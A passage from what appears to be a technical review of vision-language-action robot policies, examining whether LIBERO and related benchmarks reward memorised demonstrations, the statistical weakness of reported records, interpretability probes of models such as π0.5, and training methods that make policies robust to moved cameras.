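The multimodal lookup did better on LIBERO-Plus than seven of the nine VLAs, and its score dropped fewer points from LIBERO than any other policy's. LIBERO-Plus is meant to expose policies that depend too much on their demonstrations, but a policy can pass it, as it can LIBERO, by reusing them.

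The lookup beats seven of the nine VLAs, but the bottom three, π0, π0-FAST and SmolVLA, may not represent their designs. Grachev and colleagues used public weights, which can differ from the ones behind published results, as noted earlier for π0. π0-FAST solved 10% of the camera variants in their test but 65% in Fei and colleagues' test, while π0 solved 67% in theirs and 14% in Fei and colleagues'. Without the bottom three, the lookup beats four of six VLAs. Its lead over GR00T N1.7 is within the margin of error, and it trails MolmoAct2 by one variant.

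The result is easier to understand when the categories are split by whether they can change the motion the arm must make. Changes to the camera, instruction, lighting, background or image noise do not. The multimodal lookup solved 90% of those 300 variants and π0.5 solved 87%. A new starting pose or layout can require a motion that no demonstration contains, and on those 120 variants the lookup solved 63% and π0.5 solved 81%. Grachev and colleagues acknowledge that LIBERO-Plus largely preserves the demonstrated trajectories, and they leave new object placements, such as those of Zhou and colleagues, to future work.

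Most of LIBERO-Plus therefore measures whether a policy can recognise a familiar situation in unfamiliar images. A robot needs this ability if someone knocks its camera, but for most categories a high score is only weak evidence that the policy can produce a new motion.

On camera shifts alone, the multimodal lookup solved 73%, level with the best VLA. It avoids the error in the earlier reach example, where a policy with a rotated view turns the gripper by the same angle. The lookup's actions come from demonstrations in the robot's own coordinates, so a moved camera can harm it only by changing which frames it selects. Suppose the shift changes the features z of the current image by some vector c. The squared distance to a stored frame with features zᵢ becomes

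‖z + c − zᵢ‖² = ‖z − zᵢ‖² + 2c · (z − zᵢ) + ‖c‖².

The last term is the same for every stored frame, so only the middle term can affect which frame is nearest. Even a large change in the image may therefore leave most of the nearest neighbours unchanged. The wrist image also does not change, and a policy using only the wrist camera scores 87.5% on unperturbed LIBERO.

The LAC key raised the camera score to 88%, the highest of any policy tested, but lowered the background score from 97% to 82%. It may have put more weight on the wrist camera or less on some fixed part of the scene. A lookup that uses only the wrist camera would help check this, but Grachev and colleagues ran their ablations only on unperturbed LIBERO. With 60 variants per category, the standard error is about four points for a score of 88% and nearly six for one of 73%.

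### A small network without language

In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) audited the five benchmarks that researchers use most, including LIBERO, which they tested with a small trained network. They counted 79 papers with LIBERO results in March 2026 alone.

They call a benchmark shortcut-solvable if a policy can reach a top score without the abilities the score is supposed to show. Their probe has about 0.09 billion parameters, compared with OpenVLA's 7 billion. It consists of a pretrained image encoder and a small network that outputs actions, and it had no earlier training on robot data. On LIBERO, it receives a task number instead of the instruction text and looks up a vector it learned for that number.

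| Benchmark | Probe | Best reported |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| LIBERO-Object | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.4% | 98.8% |
| CALVIN, tested in a new scene (tasks completed out of 5) | 3.24 | 4.78 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised scenes | 59.4% | 96.1% |
| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 79.2% |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX arm | 0.0% | 97.9% |

The probe comes within a point of the best published result on three LIBERO suites, so scores on those suites can't be evidence of language understanding or of any benefit from large-scale robot training. In a LIBERO suite, the instruction only identifies which of ten tasks to perform. The lookup policy fails LIBERO-Goal without this information, while the probe solves that suite when given just a task number.

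The probe uses both cameras and proprioception, so its success doesn't show that LIBERO can be solved without visual feedback. It also doesn't show that VLAs with the same score lack broader abilities. Jiang and colleagues compare the benchmark to a written driving test, which both a good driver and someone who memorised the answers will pass.

The probe's LIBERO scores are somewhat inflated by how the model was selected. Jiang and colleagues tested versions of the network saved at several points during training and reported the best, which averaged 97.6%, while the final version averaged 95.1%. They did this openly to show what the rules permit, since LIBERO has no separate validation set. Other papers select in a similar way; *MemoryVLA* (2025), for example, tested its model every 1,000 training steps and reported LIBERO success at the best one. The 2.5 points gained by selection are several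 times the 0.45-point spread between the three leading policies compared in the first section.

*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) reports that LeRobot, a widely used software library for robot learning, limits LIBERO rollouts to slightly more steps than the longest demonstration, with a margin of as few as 15 steps on LIBERO-Long. A policy that misses a grasp and tries again may run out of time, so these limits favour policies that keep to the demonstrated pace.

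This probe scored low on RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboCasa, so it found no shortcut there, but one may still exist. For RoboCasa, Jiang and colleagues used a smaller image encoder and low-resolution images. For RoboTwin 2.0, one network had to learn 50 two-armed tasks, while on LIBERO each network learned ten. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the greater variety of objects and scenes, but the tasks may also be harder.

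Passing this audit doesn't protect a benchmark's policies from camera shifts either, as the RoboTwin 2.0-Plus results described earlier make clear.

SimplerEnv, where the probe scored zero, has a different weakness. Its tests run in simulation, but the usual training data come from a real robot, so a high score looks like successful transfer between the two. But the benchmark allows developers to train on new demonstrations recorded in the simulator. Jiang and colleagues recorded demonstrations within a few millimetres of the official test positions, trained a 22-million-parameter network for each of four tasks, and solved 91 of 96 tests. X-VLA, which has 0.9 billion parameters and broad training, had solved 92.

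### How many reported records are real

When a new policy scores slightly above the previous best on LIBERO, the gain may be luck. Jiang and colleagues found that only 19.8% of claimed records on LIBERO provably pass a significance test. The share is 19.7% for SimplerEnv, 53.3% for RoboCasa and 73.7% for RoboTwin 2.0.

"Provably" is important here because most papers publish only a total, and the test needs to know which rollouts each policy solved. Let b be the number of starting states that only the new policy solves and c the number that only the old one solves. Apart from a small correction for differences between tasks, the test statistic is

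Z = (b − c) / √(b + c),

and the gain is significant at the 5% level if Z exceeds 1.645.

Suppose the old policy fails 15 of 500 rollouts on one suite (97.0% success) and the new one fails 8 (98.4%). If all 8 failures are among the old policy's 15, then b = 7 and c = 0, so Z = 2.6 and the gain is significant. The published totals would be the same if the two policies failed on entirely different starting states, but then b = 15 and c = 8, so Z = 1.5 and the gain isn't significant.

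Jiang and colleagues therefore worked out the most and least favourable results compatible with each pair of totals. By their formulas, an improvement on a score of 97.0% over 500 rollouts can't be significant below 0.6 points, must be significant from 1.6 points, and is inconclusive in between. The other 80% of LIBERO records are thus unproven, though some may well be real improvements. LIBERO also does worse partly because many groups report results on it, so successive records lie close together.

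High baseline scores can also hide real differences between methods. The method in *Flowing With Purpose* (2026) improved on its baseline by about 1% on the four usual suites but by 10.4% on LIBERO-90, a larger set of tasks where the baseline had more room to improve.

Running the same policy again can change a rollout's outcome, which the test treats as fixed. *What Does a Skill Vocabulary Cost?* (2026) found that repeated evaluations of one trained model, mainly on LIBERO-90, differed by up to 3.5 points. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* warns that results can differ by a few percent between random seeds and recommends averaging over three seeds.

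Even with a fixed seed, a rollout may not be reproducible on a different computer. Jiang and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT on two machines with different processors but the same type of graphics card, keeping everything else the same. The simulated states diverged in all ten tasks tested, and in five of them the difference reached the images and actions. In one LIBERO-Goal rollout, a tiny numerical difference appeared at the first step, reached the images at step 54 and the actions at step 58, and had affected the recorded outcome by step 88. This supports the earlier suspicion that some of the successes lost and gained in LIBERO-MAX were due to chance, since a change in the scene alters the images far more than a different processor does.

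### Fixed starting states

LIBERO's list of starting states is fixed, so developers might have tuned their policies to those states over hundreds of papers. Jiang and colleagues generated new states with the same procedure and ran 10,000 rollouts for each of three policies. The success rate changed from 97.8% to 97.2% for Spatial Forcing, from 97.3% to 97.6% for SimVLA and from 97.6% to 97.4% for π0.5. None of these changes is distinguishable from zero.

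New starting states drawn from the same range as the official ones are just as easy for the LIBERO policies, so the policies have not overfitted the official list. The problem is that the whole range is narrow.

Jiang and colleagues do report overfitting on two other benchmarks. In CALVIN's training data, blocks can start anywhere within a range, but the official test always puts them in the same positions. With positions drawn from the full training range, X-VLA's average fell from 4.17 completed tasks out of five to 3.14. GR-1's fell from 3.24 to 2.50, and RoboFlamingo's from 2.37 to 1.87.

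They note that the newer policies lose more in absolute terms, which would fit a gradual adaptation to the test, but the relative losses are nearly equal, at 25%, 23% and 21%. The official positions may be easier than the average position in the range, and every policy would then lose about the same share whether or not its developers had tuned it to the test.

Jiang and colleagues changed SimplerEnv's block-stacking task so that the blocks started on top of other blocks instead of on the table. X-VLA's success rate fell from 59.7% to 31.3%, and that of another policy, Dexbotic, fell from 44.8% to 27.4%. They suggest that the single fixed camera caused the drop. One image can't easily show how high a block is, so the policies may treat every block as if it were on the table. With a camera looking down at 45 degrees, a block raised by 4 cm appears where a block on the table would be if it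 stood 4 cm farther from the camera. The arm would then miss by several centimetres even with the camera in its training position.

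## Evidence from inside the models

A lookup policy can match several VLAs on LIBERO, but equal scores don't show that the VLAs choose their actions the same way. For more direct evidence, researchers compare a VLA's actions with the stored demonstrations, or examine and alter the activity inside the network. Imitation learning trains a policy to stay close to the demonstrations, so closeness is evidence of trajectory memorisation only when the scene requires a different motion.

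### Actions compared with the demonstrations

Grachev and colleagues took the states that eight VLAs passed through in their LIBERO rollouts. At each state, they compared the VLA's action chunk with the prediction of their ResNet lookup, which here averaged eight neighbours. They measured agreement by R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the prediction does no better than a constant. As a reference, they made the same comparison for human demonstrations that were not in the lookup's memory.

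The R² between the human chunks and the lookup was 0.78. For the eight VLAs' chunks, it ranged from 0.63 to 0.93, and five of the VLAs matched the lookup more closely than the humans did.

A policy that had memorised no individual demonstration could produce the same result. If human chunks for a given situation scatter around a common average with variance σ², and the lookup averages eight of them equally, its prediction has a mean squared error of σ²/8 relative to the true average. The mean squared difference between a new human chunk and the prediction is σ² + σ²/8 = 9σ²/8. For a policy that had learned the true average, it is only σ²/8, one-ninth as much. If this scatter explained the whole human mismatch, such a policy would reach an R² of about 1 − 0.22/9 = 0.98. A policy that reproduced both the average and the variety of human motions would score about 0.78, like the humans.

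Grachev and colleagues also measured the distance from each VLA chunk to the nearest single chunk in the training data. The median squared distance was 0.62 to 0.99 times the median for human chunks. Exact copying would bring it to zero, so the VLAs don't usually reproduce whole recorded chunks. They stay close to the demonstrated motions in scenes where those motions are correct. Repeating the comparison after moving the target object would test memorisation better, because the recorded chunks would then be wrong.

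### The backbone as a lookup key

Most VLAs have a backbone, the vision-language model they were built from, and an action head that turns the backbone's output into motion. To test the backbones separately, Grachev and colleagues repeated the ResNet lookup but compared frames by the activations at one layer of a VLA's backbone. They did this with the backbone before and after fine-tuning on LIBERO. The table gives success rates in percent.

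| Backbone | Lookup before: LIBERO | Lookup before: LIBERO-Plus | Lookup after: LIBERO | Lookup after: LIBERO-Plus | Full VLA: LIBERO | Full VLA: LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo-1 | 62.1 | 35.5 | 87.1 | 72.6 | 95.4 | 71.4 |
| MolmoAct2 | 78.6 | 52.6 | 91.4 | 81.0 | 97.5 | 82.6 |
| SmolVLA | 76.3 | 45.0 | 86.5 | 69.3 | 82.2 | 27.9 |
| π0-FAST | 86.6 | 58.3 | 95.0 | 74.0 | 90.6 | 25.7 |
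| X-VLA | 83.3 | 62.4 | 88.6 | 78.1 | 94.5 | 64.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 (backbone frozen) | 87.6 | 66.4 | 87.6 | 66.4 | 94.9 | 80.2 |
| VLA-JEPA | 84.0 | 49.3 | 83.0 | 65.7 | 97.2 | 74.0 |
| π0.5 | 85.4 | 60.5 | 81.8 | 65.7 | 97.7 | 85.5 |
| π0 | 86.9 | 56.7 | 17.9 | 2.4 | 71.9 | 42.9 |

Fine-tuning improved the lookup for five of eight backbones on LIBERO and for seven of eight on LIBERO-Plus, so it tends to make backbones represent frames that require similar actions more similarly. Both a policy that replays stored motions and one that steers by sight need such a representation, so the improvement doesn't favour either explanation. After fine-tuning, the main differences between frames also depended less on the LIBERO suite, and therefore less on the scene, in all eight backbones.

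π0 is the exception, falling from 86.9% to 17.9%. After fine-tuning, its frames form one tight cluster per task, so the lookup finds the right task but often the wrong moment. The median gap in progress between a frame and its nearest neighbour from another demonstration grew from 2.8% to 5.2% of an episode. That is an increase of only about four control steps in a typical episode, so the lookup may have lost other information too, such as where the object was. The full π0 still solved 71.9% of rollouts, so its action head must get what it needs from other layers, from finer detail than the lookup kept, or from proprioception.

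Lookup on the fine-tuned backbone beat the full model for SmolVLA and π0-FAST on LIBERO, and also for X-VLA and Evo-1 on LIBERO-Plus, though Evo-1's lead is within the margin of error. The difference for π0-FAST on LIBERO-Plus was 48 points. Grachev and colleagues suggest that these action heads fail to use some of the useful information in the backbone. If so, the failures would arise after the model has processed the images.

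The lookup has an advantage in this comparison, though. It searches only the instructed task's demonstrations, so the backbone doesn't have to identify the task. The totals also combine all seven kinds of change, so they don't show whether X-VLA's backbone handles moved cameras, where the full model solved only 7% of variants.

### What a sparse autoencoder finds

Each layer of a VLA passes on long lists of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the network spreads each piece of information over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation list x as a sum of a few patterns from a learned dictionary:

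x ≈ z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₙvₙ, with most of the z's equal to zero.

Each pattern v is a feature, and z is its strength at that moment. Training adjusts the dictionary to make the sum match x as closely as possible. Researchers then look at when a feature is active and try to work out what it represents.

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to π0.5 and OpenVLA. For π0.5's backbone, the activations of all tokens at each time step were averaged into one list of 2,048 numbers, with at most 100 features active for each list. One feature became active at each grasp and each placement, so it appeared twice in tasks with one object and four times in tasks with two. Another was active while the arm carried something.

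They also tested whether features affect behaviour by adding a multiple of v to the activations during a rollout. When they added a feature that normally activates just before a grasp, the arm hovered over the object without picking it up. When they added the carrying feature, the arm skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination, in one case pushing the basket aside. They tried each feature on only three tasks, but the results show that π0.5 has some internal controls that work across tasks, which separate stored trajectories would not need.

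### How many features are memorised

Swann and colleagues report that these general features are rare. They labelled 30 features by hand, half as general and half as memorised, and fitted a formula to those labels to classify the rest. A feature counted as memorised if it stayed active for long stretches of a few similar episodes, and as general if it became active briefly and repeatedly across many episodes.

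| Model | Training data | Features | General | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, four layers | LIBERO | 7,175 | 188 | 97.4% |
| π0.5, four layers | DROID | 6,649 | 719 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA, five layers | LIBERO | 9,389 | 42 | 99.6% |

Swann and colleagues analysed 2,000 recordings, covering 1,545 different instructions, from DROID, a dataset of about 75,000 recordings of real robots. They classified most features as memorised, both after training on a small dataset and after training on a large and varied one. The original abstract says that most features correspond to memorised sequences from specific demonstrations, but a later version omits that statement.

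The classification formula gives reason to doubt the percentages. For LIBERO, it is

P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36l),

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a probability. Here o is the average number of times the feature switches on in the episodes where it appears, c the share of episodes where it appears, a its strength and l the share of the episode that each active stretch lasts.

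The formula classifies a weak feature that switches on briefly once in every episode, whatever the task, as memorised, even though the feature appears in every demonstration. The sum is −4.20 + 1.89 + 1.80 = −0.51, which gives a probability of 0.38. This leaves out the last two terms, which are small for such a feature. Swann and colleagues found a real example, a feature that marks the arm's home position at the start of 73% of LIBERO episodes. They acknowledge that their method probably undercounts general features.

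The comparison between datasets has a related problem, because Swann and colleagues fitted a separate formula for DROID. Under that formula, the same once-per-episode feature gets −1.78 + 0.74 + 2.36 = 1.32, or a probability of 0.79, and counts as general. Some of the difference between 97.4% and 89.2% may therefore come from the formulas. The OpenVLA row uses the LIBERO formula, but its network had apparently been fine-tuned on LIBERO-Spatial, while the recorded activations came from LIBERO-Goal.

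The label "memorised" is also broad. It can apply to any feature confined to one or two scenes, and LIBERO has only about 20 scenes, each with many demonstrations. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which uses the same four statistics to compare VLAs with world-action models, also counts object-specific features as memorised. But a feature that recognises the milk carton would be useful to a policy that reaches for the carton wherever it stands.

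A dictionary of about 2,000 features for 1,693 LIBERO episodes is also large enough to include features that only distinguish one episode from another. Counting the "memorised" features in a network that had never seen robot data would show how many appear without robot training. Swann and colleagues trained an autoencoder on such a network, an ordinary image encoder, but describe only how its activity looked.

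Averaging the activations may also hide information. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) replaced activations in π0.5 with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them. When they averaged over the 50 action tokens first, the success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, although the reconstruction captured over 95% of the variance. Swann and colleagues averaged mainly over image tokens, in a different part of the network, so this result is a reason for caution about averaging but doesn't directly refute their findings.

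The number of features is also a poor measure of how much each one contributes to the robot's actions. The grasping and carrying features are two of the 32 general features in their layer, yet both appear in more than 99% of LIBERO episodes. Adding memorised features sometimes pushed the arm in one direction and sometimes appeared to set off a memorised motion. The second effect is more like trajectory memorisation, but Swann and colleagues don't report how often it occurred.

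### Cutting the links between images, text and actions

Cutting a network's internal connections can also show which information it uses. Tokens exchange information through attention, which updates each token with a weighted mix of the others. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) blocked attention between chosen groups of tokens in π0.5 and ran 200 rollouts per suite. The table gives success rates in percent.

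| Links cut | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5 | 99.5 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| Images to actions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Text to actions | 99.0 | 98.0 | 96.5 | 39.0 |
| Between images and text | 77.0 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 |
| Between images and text, and text to actions | 70.5 | 46.0 | 10.5 | 71.5 |

Cutting the link from images to actions makes π0.5 fail almost completely, which is further evidence that it does not blindly replay memorised trajectories. Cutting the link from text to actions does little harm on three suites because the image tokens already contain information from the instruction.

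In the last row, the instruction can't affect the actions, yet π0.5 still completes 71.5% of LIBERO-Long, so it must be identifying those tasks from the scene. On LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't indicate the task, its success rate falls to 10.5%, about chance level.

The last two rows also show why these experiments need careful interpretation. On LIBERO-Long, cutting a further link raised success from 0.0% to 71.5%. The model can't have failed after the first cut for lack of information, since the second cut removed more. The first cut must have put the network into a state that it couldn't handle. The same effect could partly explain the collapse without images. Shi and colleagues note that cutting only the links from the instruction tokens to the actions lowers π0.5's success rate by only 1.3 points, so a cut isn't harmful in itself. They also warn against equating these failures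 with those in unfamiliar scenes.

Their masking test checks more directly whether a policy looks at the object. They painted the target out of the camera images with background but left it physically in place. Success fell by an average of 76 points for π0.5, 60 for OpenVLA-OFT and 48 for OpenVLA. A policy that only recognised the rest of the scene and went to the usual spot would still have found the object. *LIBERO-VPro* had found much smaller losses from hiding the target, perhaps because its masks still showed where the object was. OpenVLA's success fell even more, by 69 points, when Shi and colleagues painted out the whole robot, which fits the earlier suggestion that some policies use their images largely to follow the arm's progress.

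OpenVLA-OFT probably can't keep its LIBERO-Goal score with an empty instruction, which would resolve the earlier puzzle of how it could. When Grant and colleagues tested it with an empty instruction, it scored 96.0% on LIBERO-Object but only 12.0% on LIBERO-Goal, close to chance. They ran only 50 rollouts per suite, but the drop from 98.8% on LIBERO-Goal is far too large to be sampling noise.

### Copying one task's activations into another

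Grant and colleagues make the strongest claim about memorisation based on a model's internal activations. They recorded a policy's activations during a successful rollout of task A, then overwrote the policy's activations with them while it attempted task B in a different scene. π0.5 followed the path of task A in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. They conclude that its activations hold a "coordinate-bound motor program", a motion tied to fixed places in the workspace, and that this explains why VLAs fail when objects move.

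The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than that, because Grant and colleagues made the change so late in the network. They overwrote layers 16 and 17 of π0.5's action head, the last two of its 18 layers (numbered from 0), at all 50 action positions and at every step. By then the network has nearly finished computing the motion, so little remains that could respond to the new scene. Even a policy that steered perfectly by sight would produce A's motion if someone replaced its nearly finished output with A's. The rates were much lower for SmolVLA (52.1%) and GR00T N1.5 (57.0%). Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's lower rate to its repeated mixing of image information into the action layers.

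Changing activations earlier in the network would leave more layers in which the scene could affect the result. A simpler option is a probe, a small model trained to read one quantity from the activations. Swann and colleagues cite probes that recovered object positions and other states from most of OpenVLA's layers with over 90% accuracy. A probe could help explain why a gripper closes where an object used to be. If it recovered the object's new position while the arm went to the old one, the policy would have encoded the change without using it to guide the arm.

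## Retraining and redesign experiments

A probe can show whether a network encodes an object's new position, but not whether the policy would succeed if its action head used that information. Researchers can test a suspected cause more directly by changing it, retraining the policy and checking whether the failure goes away. Most published fixes for moved cameras amount to such experiments, although few change only one thing.

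### More cameras, same motions

The simplest fix is to train on more camera positions. Fei and colleagues replayed the recorded actions of LIBERO demonstrations in altered scenes and kept the runs that succeeded. They collected 4,000 trajectories each for moved cameras, new lighting, new backgrounds, image noise and reworded instructions, and 2,400 with extra objects. More than 20,000 remained after filtering, and they trained OpenVLA-OFT on these for another 100,000 steps. The table compares the success rates, in percent, of this model and the earlier version trained on all suites on the filtered LIBERO-Plus variants.

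| Policy | Camera | Starting pose | Instruction | Lighting | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, all suites | 55.6 | 21.7 | 81.0 | 92.7 | 91.0 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
| Retrained | 92.8 | 30.3 | 85.8 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 89.3 | 77.6 |

On camera variants, Fei and colleagues' model beats the next best model, π0-FAST, by 27.7 points; π0-FAST solved 65.1% of them. Fei and colleagues report this lead as 37.2 points, but that figure is the gain over their own baseline.

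The retrained policy still fails most variants with a new starting pose. Its 30.3% is well below UniVLA's 46.2% and slightly below the 31.9% of the ordinary OpenVLA-OFT. The training set probably explains this, because it has no variants with a new starting pose. Every trajectory in it also repeats recorded actions, so retraining gave the policy new images but no new motions. That is enough when only the camera moves, but not when the arm starts somewhere else. (Fei and colleagues also left out displaced objects, because they could not generate reliable trajectories for them automatically.)

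The experiment shows that OpenVLA-OFT's network can handle moved cameras, so its original failure came from what it had learned. The retrained policy may still not have learned how a camera's position affects an image. The training cameras differ from the test cameras by 5 degrees on the sphere around the scene. If every test view has a training view that close, the policy could treat each new view as if it were the nearest training view. In the first section's reach example, moving the camera 5 degrees causes a miss of only 1.7 cm, which a wrist camera might help to correct.

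### Two views of the same moment

In ordinary training on many cameras, nothing tells the network that two pictures show the same moment. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, added an objective that does. They fine-tuned π0.5, whose action head uses flow matching: it starts from random numbers and turns them into an action chunk in small steps, and the network predicts the direction of each step. Their training works as follows:

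1. They reset the simulator to a moment in a LIBERO demonstration and render it from the nominal camera and from a moved one. The objects, the arm, the instruction and the demonstrated action chunk *a* are the same for both images. They made 338,575 such pairs from 2,000 episodes.
2. They blend the chunk with random noise ε to get x = tε + (1 − t)a, where t sets the share of noise. From x and one of the images, the network must predict u = ε − a, the direction from the action to the noise. (To produce an action, the policy follows this direction backwards.)
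3. The network makes one prediction for each view with the same t and ε, v₀ for the nominal camera and vₚ for the moved one. The ordinary loss is the average squared error of the two.
4. The consistency term adds λ‖vₚ − v₀‖², the squared difference between the two predictions, with λ = 0.1.

The policy needs the pairs only during training. At test time it receives one image, with no information about the camera.

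The consistency term may look redundant, since both predictions already have the same target. Huang and colleagues show what it changes by rewriting the loss. Let v̄ be the mean of the two predictions and δ half their difference. The ordinary loss equals ‖v̄ − u‖² + ‖δ‖², and the consistency term raises the weight on ‖δ‖² from 1 to about 2.8. (The exact factor depends on how they average the two losses.)

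Suppose the correct value of one number is 10. If the network predicts 8 from one camera view and 12 from the other, the ordinary loss is 4, the same as if it predicts 12 from both. The consistency term raises the first loss to 11.3 and leaves the second at 4. Training therefore penalises errors that depend on the camera more than errors that both views share.

### What each control isolates

Huang and colleagues compared four ways of training π0.5. They masked the wrist camera during training and testing because its unchanged view would have hidden the effect of the moved camera. The table gives success rates in percent, first with the nominal camera and then on the LIBERO-Plus camera variants.

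| Training | Nominal camera | All camera variants | Camera slid back | Camera moved over the sphere | Camera turned in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal camera only | 91.1 | 16.8 | 1.1 | 13.2 | 45.7 |
| Mixed cameras | 78.7 | 74.7 | 68.4 | 75.7 | 78.2 |
| Same moments from two cameras | 93.6 | 79.8 | 72.7 | 79.9 | 87.2 |
| Same pairs plus consistency | 94.2 | 87.2 | 81.9 | 87.9 | 90.6 |

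Adding varied cameras to the training data gives by far the largest gain, 58 points. The mixed-camera data come from LIBERO-Plus's public training set, so the trajectories changed along with the cameras, but the cameras probably account for most of the gain. Training on the mixed data also lowers performance with the nominal camera by 12 points.

The next 5 points are harder to attribute because Huang and colleagues replaced the LIBERO-Plus data with their own pairs, which differ in the choice of frames and cameras. Each pair also includes the nominal view, which may be why success with the nominal camera recovered. The results in the first two rows each come from a single training run.

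Only the last step, which added the consistency term, isolates the cause of its gain. Huang and colleagues trained the model three times with the term and three times without it, using the same images and the same number of training steps. The worst run with the term solved 86.9% of the camera variants, compared with 80.7% for the best run without it. Some of the 7.4-point gain may come from tuning, since they compared values of λ on the test variants.

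Huang and colleagues also ran a control in which the consistency term compared views of different moments. Success fell to 25.8% on the camera variants and 50.8% with the nominal camera. They conclude that the gain depends on correctly matched views and not on a general smoothing of the predictions. But the mismatched term pushes the network to give the same answer for different situations, and their derivation shows that this works against the ordinary loss. A consistency term between two recoloured copies of the same view would better test whether smoothing alone helps.

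### Small turns and changes of distance

Small camera shifts can sharply reduce success, at least for a policy without a wrist camera. In the first row of the table, the camera stayed in place and turned by only 2 to 10 degrees, and success fell from 91.1% to 45.7%. Fei and colleagues' pooled scores did not show whether shifts this small had such a large effect.

Sliding the camera back lowered success even further, to 1.1%, although it leaves every direction in the scene unchanged. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that moving the camera distorts the length of the first planned motion more than its direction. A reach looks shorter from farther away, so a policy that hasn't learned to account for distance may stop too early.

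Of the camera variants, 313 slide the camera back, 992 move it over the sphere and 294 turn it in place. The turns therefore make up 18% of the camera variants, whereas the earlier estimate for UniVLA was based on a third. With the correct count, UniVLA could have solved up to 10% of the small turns, which is still very few.

Without the wrist image, π0.5 solved 16.8% of all camera variants, compared with 72% to 75% in the earlier comparisons, where its wrist camera was working. The training set-ups differ, but most of π0.5's apparent robustness seems to come from the wrist image. Missing proprioception can't explain the low score, because Huang and colleagues kept that input.

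### Correcting the visual features

A lighter fix would correct only the policy's visual features. Huang and colleagues describe *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) as taking this approach, with a module that recalibrates the policy's visual representation at deployment. If such a small correction were enough, the fault would lie mainly in how the policy encodes an unfamiliar view, and the knowledge needed for the motion would be intact.

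Before settling on the consistency term, Huang and colleagues tried their own changes to the features, with little success. In one attempt they gave the policy extra features that stay stable across views, taken from VGGT, a network that recovers 3D geometry from images. The policy solved only 15.3% of the camera variants. Replacing the extra features with ones from another scene, or with a constant, made little difference, so the policy had apparently learned to ignore them.

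In another attempt, Huang and colleagues blocked the action head's direct access to the image features and forced the information through a narrow channel. This version scored 67.4%, compared with 71.4% for ordinary training on the same 30% of the data. The runs were exploratory, and the researchers don't claim that they rule out fixes to the features. But the results suggest that supplying a view-stable description of the scene isn't enough if the policy can succeed in training without it.

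### Predicting actions in the camera's frame

The images show the scene from the camera's viewpoint, but the commands describe motion along the robot's axes, so a policy has to learn the rotation between the camera's axes and the robot's. A policy trained with one camera can learn a single fixed rotation, whereas training with many requires it to infer the rotation from each image.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Actions in Camera Space*, took this step out of the network. (They are a different group from those behind LIBERO-MAX and *Seeing Is Not Reaching*.) Their method, Observation-Centric VLA, trains the policy to predict each motion along the camera's axes. Software then converts the motion to the robot's axes:

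Δp_robot = R · Δp_camera,

where R is the rotation between the two sets of axes. If the bowl is 10 cm to the right of the gripper in the camera's view, the correct output is "10 cm to the right" wherever the camera stands. Only R changes.

The method requires someone to remeasure R whenever the camera moves. If something knocks the camera and nobody remeasures R, the gripper moves at the wrong angle, as in the reach example in the first section.

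Zhang, Duan and colleagues tested the idea on five tasks in another simulator, ManiSkill2. They rendered each demonstration from 20 cameras, drawn from a pool of 300,000 random ones. Over 500 rollouts, switching to the camera's frame raised success from 45.2% to 53.2% for a policy with continuous actions and from 38.6% to 52.4% for one with discrete actions. For the continuous policy, the gain was 17 points on picking up a cube but only 4 on picking an object from clutter. Because the test cameras came from the same pool as the training cameras, the experiment shows that the camera's frame makes a mixture of views easier to learn from, but not that it helps with views outside the mixture.

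### Estimating the camera's pose

*From Fixed to Free Cameras* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced CamVLA, which removes the need for calibration. From one image, the network predicts both a motion in the camera's frame and the camera's position and orientation relative to the robot. Software then combines the two predictions. Training uses the true camera pose as a label, but the policy doesn't receive it at test time.

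An error in the estimated camera position does no harm. A point p in the camera's frame lies at Rp + τ in the robot's frame, where τ is the camera's position. For a motion from p₁ to p₂,

(Rp₂ + τ) − (Rp₁ + τ) = R(p₂ − p₁),

so τ cancels and only the estimated rotation matters.

Li and colleagues tested CamVLA without a wrist camera on six tasks in the RLBench simulator. The camera moved around the robot's base over a range of 180 degrees. They trained the policies on views 15 degrees apart and tested them on the views in between, at 5-degree steps. On these unseen views, CamVLA raised π0's success rate from 33.2% to 51.4% and GR00T N1.7's from 28.4% to 38.4%.

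Most of the gain seems to come from the change of frame. Replacing the estimated rotation with the true one raised success by only 0.9 points, to 52.3%. The estimated rotation was off by 1.4 degrees on average, which moves the end of a 20 cm reach by half a centimetre.

CamVLA's success rate is about 18 points higher than π0's in both familiar and unseen views. For each gap between two training views, Li and colleagues report the higher of the two views' success rates, and these averaged 54.4% for CamVLA and 36.5% for π0. CamVLA's advantage therefore came mainly from learning better from a mixture of cameras, since neither model lost much in the views between them.

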